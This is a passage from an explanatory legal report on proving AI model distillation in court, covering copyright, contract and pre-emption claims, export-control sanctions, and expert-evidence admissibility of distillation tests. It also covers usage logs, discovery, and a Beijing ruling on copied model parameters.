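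This comparison resembles subtracting a reference model, because similarity counted as evidence only where the shared source could not explain it. A judge can read three short texts and follow the reasoning without statistics, but doing the same with the token probabilities of two models is much harder. Ross did not dispute on appeal that its contractors had copied headnotes, so the Third Circuit did not have to approve the method.

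The appeals court instead decided two legal questions. First, it held that the headnotes were original, because editors had to choose which points to include and how to express them. Second, it held that Ross's use was "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Ross had used the headnotes as an intermediate step, but for a service that competed directly with Westlaw. The court did not accept that hiding the headnotes from users made the copying fair.

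Commentators disagree about the ruling. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance (2026) argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's case differs from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI because Ross's system did not generate text, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross's product competed more directly with Thomson Reuters's.

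The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but courts elsewhere can disagree with it. In 2025, for example, two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books to train language models, although the judge in Anthropic's case held that this finding did not excuse the company's library of pirated copies.

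On fair use alone, a distiller is in much the same position as Ross, because it copies text from a commercial service to build a substitute for that service. Training a chatbot on novels is less similar. But fair use matters only if the copied text is under copyright. Unlike Westlaw's headnotes, which human editors wrote, most of the text that distillers collect was written by a model. *Ross* would therefore help a provider only if the distiller had copied text that people wrote and the provider still owned, such as a system prompt.

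### Contract claims and pre-emption

A plaintiff suing for breach of contract generally has to show that the defendant agreed to the contract, that the plaintiff kept its side, that the defendant broke a promise, and that the plaintiff suffered a loss as a result. The plaintiff doesn't have to address secrecy or authorship, or show that the student resembles the teacher.

How much a provider must prove about training depends on which of its terms it says the customer broke. If the terms prohibit false identities, use from China or automated extraction, the customer breaks them before any training begins, and the provider's own logs may be enough. If the terms prohibit using outputs to develop competing models, the provider needs evidence of how the outputs were used. Its logs may also show this if the distiller used the teacher to prepare training data, as Anthropic says Zhipu did. Otherwise,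 the provider may need to test the student or obtain the training records.

The provider must also show that the promise binds the company it is suing. A researcher who opens an account for work may bind the employer, but a reseller is usually a separate business. A developer that buys Claude's text from a data vendor, as Anthropic alleges SenseTime did, may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. The provider could instead sue the developer for interfering with the provider's contract with whoever did accept them, as Thomson Reuters did alongside its copyright claim against Ross. It would generally have to show that the developer knew about the contract and deliberately caused the breach. Ordering a new collection of Claude's answers might meet that test, but buying an existing dataset might not.

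Proving loss is also difficult. The distiller may have paid for every request, so the provider would have to show harm beyond unpaid fees, such as customers who switched to the student. That harm again depends on how much distillation improved the student.

The accused company could also argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract claim. Under 17 U.S.C. 301, states can't enforce rights equivalent to copyright in material that falls within copyright's general subject matter. Contracts are mostly a matter of state law, so a contractual ban on copying may be unenforceable if it creates an equivalent right.

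In *ML Genius v. Google*, this defense defeated a claim backed by strong evidence of copying. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, marked some of them by mixing straight and curly apostrophes in a pattern that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. Google then displayed lyrics containing the pattern. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued over its terms of service, which prohibited copying them. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law pre-empted the claim.

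Other courts have been more willing to enforce such promises. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago upheld a license that limited the use of a telephone directory on CD, although the listings had no copyright. The court reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only those who agree to it. But in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge in California dismissed a contract claim over scraped posts from X, partly because X was trying to control the copying of material that belonged to its users. A distiller could make a similar argument about outputs that the provider's terms assign to customers.

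A provider might reply that section 301 does not apply because text without a human author is outside the subject matter of copyright. But courts often treat that subject matter as broader than what copyright protects, and the *ProCD* court included unprotected telephone listings in it. The safest contract claims are therefore probably those about false identities and misuse of accounts, which have no equivalent in copyright. A ban on training competing models restricts more than copying and may also survive, but this is less certain.

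| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Specific information was secret, valuable for that reason and reasonably protected | Hidden traces or system prompts; security measures; whether ordinary customers could get the same information |
| Trade secret | The defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly | Usage records, false identities and internal messages; for use, training data and tests of the student |
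| Copyright | The plaintiff owns a copyright in the text | Proof of human authorship; contracts assigning rights |
| Copyright | The defendant copied protected expression | Saved copies; or access records together with close similarity |
| Contract | The defendant, or someone acting for it, accepted the terms | Account, payment and employment records |
| Contract | The defendant broke a promise about access | Usage records |
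| Contract | The defendant broke a promise about training | Training data, requests that reveal training, tests of the student |
| Contract | The breach caused a loss | Lost sales, investigation costs, evidence of how much the student improved |
| Interference with contract | The defendant knew of someone else's contract and caused its breach | Dealings with resellers and data vendors |

### Government measures without a trial

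The US government can penalize a foreign company for distillation without proving any of these claims in court. It can add the company to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which bars exporters from supplying it with certain American products without a license. Officials from several departments decide whom to add. Just Security explains that they need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

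Usage records alone might meet that standard, since officials could treat the extraction itself as the harmful activity, whether or not a model was trained on the text. The mistaken dates in the September advisory would give a defendant a lot to challenge at trial, but they would be less of an obstacle to a listing. The department had already listed Zhipu in January 2025, for helping to modernize China's military through AI rather than for distillation.

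Just Security's 2026 proposal has three stages. The first would add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, with a presumption that the government would refuse licenses. In the second, the president would declare a national emergency over the theft of AI capabilities and could stop American cloud companies from supplying the listed developers with computing power for training. The government could also sanction individual researchers and the operators of proxy services. If the developers still did not stop, the third stage would impose full blocking sanctions on them, which would freeze any assets within US reach and bar Americans from dealing with them.

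This is a proposal. The White House's April memo and the September advisory make public accusations, but neither is an export listing or a sanction. Just Security acknowledges that each stage would depend on whether the government can build an evidentiary record. It recommends setting clear conditions for lifting the penalties, such as a verifiable commitment to end the campaigns and dismantle the fraudulent accounts.

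## Whether a court would admit and believe the tests

Before a jury in an American federal court can hear about any of these tests, the judge has to admit the testimony of the expert who ran it. At this stage, the judge decides only whether the method is reliable enough for the jury to hear about. The jury then decides whether to believe the expert and how much weight to give the result alongside the other evidence. In a trial without a jury, the judge makes both decisions.

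### The rule for expert evidence

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The words "more likely than not" entered the rule in December 2023. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had treated these conditions as questions of weight, so they admitted doubtful experts and left their flaws to cross-examination. The last condition also changed: the old wording required that the expert "has reliably applied" the methods, while the new wording concerns the opinion itself, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule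 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*. An expert could run Rawat and colleagues' reference-based test correctly and still fail this condition by concluding from it that the defendant had queried the teacher.

To judge reliability, courts use five factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects:

1. whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
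2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication
3. its known or potential error rate
4. whether standards control how experts use it
5. whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

Judges can weigh these factors as they see fit, and a method can be admitted without satisfying all of them. General acceptance used to decide admissibility in federal courts, but judges there must now assess reliability themselves, as the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains. Some states, including California and New York, still require general acceptance for new scientific techniques, which could hurt a provider whose contract claim is heard in one of those states' courts.

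*Daubert* also requires the evidence to fit the question in dispute. In the Supreme Court's example, astronomy can establish whether a night was dark, but a full moon doesn't help to show that someone behaved irrationally that night. The Court added in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too large. Many distillation tests are more open to challenge on these grounds than on their statistics.

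### Three methods under the *Daubert* factors

No published American decision has applied these factors to a test for distillation, so the table is a forecast.

| Factor | Reference-based likelihood test | Planted watermark | Weight independence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 26 students with known teachers, plus a retest by another team | Several teams have trained students on marked and unmarked text | 210 pairs of models with known histories |
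| Publication | Very recent, with little time for criticism | Several papers since 2024 | Published in 2025 |
| Error rate | Changes with the teacher and threshold; unmeasured for models that were never distilled | Calculable for models that never met marked text | Set by the investigator in the simple version; measured on 141 independent pairs in the robust one |
| Standards | No agreed prompts, candidates, reference model or threshold | Strong if the provider fixed the key and procedure beforehand | A fixed procedure with few choices |
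| Acceptance | Researchers dispute whether such tests can prove training at all | Better established for identifying text than for identifying students | Uses a standard statistical technique, but in a new setting |

The reference-based test is the easiest of the three to challenge. An opposing expert could rerun it with conversation prompts or a different reference model, and either change can make it miss the teacher even when the calculations are correct. The defense could also cite a result that jurors would remember, in which the same method ranked two Chinese models as the most likely teachers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

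The plaintiff could improve its chances by distilling practice students from its own teacher, settling every choice about the test before running it on the defendant's model, and offering a narrower opinion. A judge might well let an expert testify that training made this teacher's text more predictable to the defendant's model than text by nine named alternatives. The opinion that the defendant distilled the teacher goes beyond what the data support, and a careful judge could exclude it while admitting the rest.

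A watermark test does much better on the error rate because the provider chose the key at random. The defense would start by challenging the software, since Sander and colleagues found that mishandling repeated phrases can make a model test positive even if it wasn't trained on watermarked text. The defense's expert would want to inspect the code and run it on models known not to have been trained on such text. That requires the key, which the provider won't want to publish. Judges routinely handle this kind of problem with protective orders, which could limit the key to outside experts who promise not to disclose it.

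Even if the software is sound, the defense can challenge the fit between the test and the disputed fact. The plaintiff's expert would have to explain why marked text on ordinary web pages could not account for a mark this strong in this subject. Without that explanation, the p-value is accurate but of little help with the disputed fact, like the evidence about the moon in the Supreme Court's example.

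The weight independence test would probably have the least trouble with reliability. The plaintiff would have more trouble showing relevance, because a match proves weight reuse, not distillation. If the complaint alleges only that the defendant trained on the teacher's answers, the judge could exclude the test. If it also alleges copied weights, the defense would argue that both models descend from a public one. Cruder comparisons, like the original one in the Solar dispute, would probably be excluded as unreliable because they don't provide an error rate.

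### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to experts, but a party might offer an AI system's output without an expert. A police officer, for example, could testify about a facial recognition match without knowing how the software works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the conditions of Rule 702 to such output. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.

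The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. Furman, the committee's chair, reports that most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and a few thought there was no problem to solve yet. The committee rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence and to require an expert except in exceptional circumstances. It then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

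The delay makes little difference to a distillation case, since the plaintiff would call an expert anyway. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that experts already have to show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). This requirement covers an expert who uses a language model to score how similar two models' answers are, or a neural network to recognize a teacher model's style.

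The draft's explanatory note still gives lawyers a useful list of questions. Under the note, judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether anyone could reproduce its output, whether independent evaluators had examined it, and whether the opposing party had access to it. If nobody could explain how the system reached its result, the judge would usually exclude the result unless validation studies showed a low error rate. Style classifiers made by fine-tuning a language model would need such studies. A classifier that counts words is less accurate, but an expert could show the jury which words it relied on.

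### What forensic science learned about error rates

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists that advised President Obama, reviewed methods in which an examiner compares two samples and decides whether they have the same source. Courts had admitted fingerprint and firearm comparisons for decades, and some examiners had claimed that their methods never erred. The council argued that the only way to learn how often examiners erred was to give many of them samples whose source the researchers knew, then count the mistakes.

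Few studies had done this properly. The council found two for fingerprints, and concluded that the rate of false matches could be as high as one in 306 based on one study and one in 18 based on the other. For firearms, it found only one well-designed study, where the estimated rate was one in 66 but could be as high as one in 46. A juror who heard an examiner say that a match was certain would probably have guessed a much lower rate.

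In a distillation case, then, the jury needs the test's measured rate of false matches along with the match. A very small probability of coincidence can't replace that rate. Suppose that only one person in a billion would match a DNA sample by chance, but the laboratory mixes up samples once in every thousand tests. The chance of a false match is then about one in a thousand, however rare the DNA profile is. Similarly, Rawat and colleagues' test produced tiny p-values but sometimes named the wrong teacher.

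Judges often admitted forensic methods long before anyone had measured their error rates, so a court's decision to admit a test for distillation would not show that the test works. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the advisory committee's reporter recalls trying to tighten the rules by drafting a special one for forensic experts, with help from Eric Lander, who had co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The committee rejected the draft and amended the general rule on expert testimony instead.

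### Getting usage logs into evidence

A provider's logs need less scientific support than a test of the student, but the provider must still authenticate them by showing that they are what it claims. It must also show that the hearsay rule does not exclude them. That rule generally bars using statements made outside court to prove that they are true.

Authentication is usually easy. The provider needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the logs genuine, such as testimony that its system records requests accurately. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify this in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for copied data, typically based on a matching hash. Furman stresses that a Rule 902(13) certificate establishes authenticity but does not assure reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses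 a complaint that Rule 901(b)(9), which covers the output of processes and systems, confuses the two. The defendant can accept that a log is genuine and still argue that the clock was wrong or that the records are incomplete.

Hearsay is also a small obstacle to admitting the raw logs. Federal appeals courts have generally held that records a machine creates automatically are not hearsay, because no person made a statement. If people entered some of the information, the provider can use the business-records exception in Rule 803(6). It covers records that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the events, as a regular practice of the business, unless the opponent shows that the records are untrustworthy.

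The prompts should also be admissible. Most are instructions, which contain no assertions and so are not hearsay. A prompt that does contain an assertion, such as "this data is for our next model", is admissible against the defendant as its own statement if an employee wrote it about their work. The provider first has to show that the author was an employee.

The analysis that links the accounts to a company is much harder to admit. An investigator's report naming Moonshot is not a routine business record, especially if the provider commissioned it with a lawsuit in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to admit a railroad's report on its own accident as a business record, because such reports were mainly used in litigation rather than in running the railroad. The provider would need a witness to explain the attribution, probably an expert under Rule 702.

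That witness could not keep the method secret. Federal civil rules require an expert witness to disclose the basis for every opinion and the data behind it before trial. If OpenAI withheld its technical evidence against Moonshot in court, as it has in public, the judge would probably exclude the attribution. A protective order could keep the details from Moonshot's engineers while letting its lawyers and outside experts examine them. If OpenAI wouldn't accept that, it would need other evidence of who sent the requests.

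Intelligence agencies may have relevant evidence, but if the government successfully withholds it as a state secret, a private plaintiff can't use it. The September advisory wouldn't replace that evidence by itself, because it gives the agencies' conclusions without the records behind them. The defense could also cite the mistaken dates as evidence that those conclusions are unreliable.

### How sure the court has to be

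The amount of proof that a plaintiff or prosecutor needs rises as the case goes on.

| Stage | Standard | What might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | Specific facts that, if true, make the claim plausible | Detailed logs connected to the defendant, perhaps with a positive test |
| Preliminary injunction | The plaintiff will probably win, and waiting would cause harm that money can't repair | Strong logs and tests; judges can relax the rules of evidence |
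| Summary judgment | Whether a reasonable jury could find for the side opposing the motion | Evidence that the party could present in admissible form at trial |
| Civil verdict | Preponderance of the evidence: more likely than not | Admissible proof of each part of the claim |
| Criminal indictment | Probable cause | A credible account of the crime and who committed it |
| Criminal conviction | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Proof that leaves no reasonable innocent explanation |

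Rule 702 also uses the phrase "more likely than not", but applies it to whether the test is reliable, not to whether the defendant distilled the teacher. A civil jury could believe everything the expert says about the test and still think a public dataset explains the result.

Judges usually tell jurors to decide each element of a claim separately, not to combine probabilities as a statistician would. If a case depends on four independent facts and each is 60% likely, the chance that all four are true is 13%. Yet a jury that found each fact more likely than not would have to find for the plaintiff. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. It favors a provider whose case depends on many moderately strong inferences, so the defense will do better by attacking the weakest one, which is usually the claim that the text was used to train the named model.

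Jurors may also mistake a p-value for the probability of innocence. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude evidence when the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor multiplied assumed probabilities for a couple's appearance and car, and told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would match. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction, partly because the prosecution had offered no evidence for the separate probabilities or shown that the traits were independent. An expert who multiplied likelihood ratios for dozens of shared mistakes would face the same objection.

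In a criminal case, prosecutors could charge trade secret theft or computer fraud, but they would have to prove that a particular person or company acted with the required knowledge and intent. A test of the student can't show which engineer ordered the collection or whether anyone knew that the data came from fraudulent accounts. The test's error rate is also a bigger problem in a criminal case, because guilt must be proved beyond a reasonable doubt. Even if an investigator starts out 80% sure that the named model was the teacher, a positive result from the reference-based test leaves a 5% chance that it was not, using the cautious estimate of the test's error rate. Courts avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt, but a jury could fairly decide that a 5% chance is enough.

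### What discovery can settle

If the complaint survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can use discovery to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. This could make most of the tests unnecessary. The plaintiff would ask for the training data, the code that assembled it, records of each training run, and messages about where the data came from. Courts have already dealt with requests like these. In The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, OpenAI let the plaintiffs search its training data on machines OpenAI controlled.

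A provider with complete logs could search the defendant's training files for the exact answers it had sent. Two writers will not produce the same thousand-word reasoning trace by coincidence, so a match would prove copying without any theory of how student models learn. Download scripts, invoices and file histories could then show whether the text came from fraudulent accounts, a data vendor or a public dataset, which no test of the student model can do. Training logs could identify the model trained on that text.

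Discovery could also show how much the distilled text helped. With the defendant's data and an earlier checkpoint, an expert could repeat only the final fine-tuning, with and without the teacher's text, and compare the two models. This would still be expensive for a large model, but far less so than repeating all of its training, and it would give the court a much better basis for damages than a guess from benchmark scores.

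Companies must preserve relevant records once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A public accusation like Anthropic's in February 2026 would probably trigger this duty. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a company loses electronic records that it should have kept, because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nothing can replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the lost records were unfavorable to the company, or enter judgment against it, only after finding that it intended to deprive its opponent of them. Deleting training data the week after an accusation might meet that standard, but deleting it to save storage would not.

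Tests of the student matter most when the records are missing or unavailable. In a Chinese software dispute, the video software company Meishe accused ByteDance's app Douyin of copying, and ByteDance refused to hand over source code, according to the technology site OFweek. The court instead compared decompiled code, which software reconstructs from the finished program, and found it substantially similar to Meishe's. In a distillation case, if the student's weights are public, the plaintiff's expert can likewise download and test the model without the defendant's help.

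Most developers that American companies accuse of distillation keep their records in China, whose Data Security Law prohibits giving locally stored data to foreign courts without government approval. An American judge can order a company to produce the records anyway and penalize it for refusing, but the penalties have little effect on a company with few American assets. If the company never appears in court, the judge can enter a default judgment, treating the complaint's factual allegations about liability as true. The plaintiff would then win without running any tests, though it could struggle to collect, since Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments.

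### The Beijing ruling on copied parameters

A Chinese court has decided a case in which the defendant could not produce records of how it built its model. On June 15, 2020, Douyin launched an effect that turned users into manga characters in real time. Fifty days later, the company Yiruike launched a similar effect in its app B612. Douyin sued, alleging that Yiruike had copied its model's structure and parameters. A district court in Beijing found unfair competition, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision on March 31, 2025.

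The most detailed official account is in 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室's *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook of technology disputes from the Beijing Communist Party committee's office for law-based governance. The court had technical experts compare the images from the two effects and the models behind them. The images were very similar in overall style, small details and flaws. The models were also highly similar in structure, in activation functions (the simple formulas that transform signals inside a network) and in the data in their convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images.

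Yiruike replied that it had commissioned an outside developer to build the effect independently. The court said Yiruike had to prove this, but the company produced no adequate records of the development process, the training data or the tuning of parameters. According to the Supreme People's Court's summary in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, the judges found it "highly probable" that Yiruike had directly used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model. They based this on Yiruike's opportunity to access that model, the comparison of the two models, and the lack of evidence of independent development.

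Douyin had asked for more than five million yuan and received 1.6 million, about 220,000 US dollars, including costs. Douyin won under a general clause against unfair competition, not under copyright law, as China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* explains. The judges reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the model, which it trained on hand-drawn characters, and that Yiruike had avoided that expense by taking the result.

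The comparison was probably sound, since closely matching convolutional layers are strong evidence of weight reuse. But the casebook gives no figure for the similarity and mentions no unrelated models as controls, and an American judge applying the *Daubert* factors would want both.

An American court would also treat Yiruike's missing records differently. The burden of persuasion stays with the plaintiff throughout the trial, and the defendant doesn't formally have to prove independent development. A jury could still doubt a company that says it trained a model itself but has no record of doing so.

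The ruling concerns weight reuse, so its treatment of the burden of proof could matter more for distillation than its technical comparison. If a provider showed that a developer had collected answers from the provider's model and that the two models closely matched, a court following the same approach could require the developer to show what it had trained on. The match would be weaker evidence than Douyin had, because language models can resemble each other for many innocent reasons. The casebook cautions that similarity arising from public research or legitimate improvements should remain lawful.
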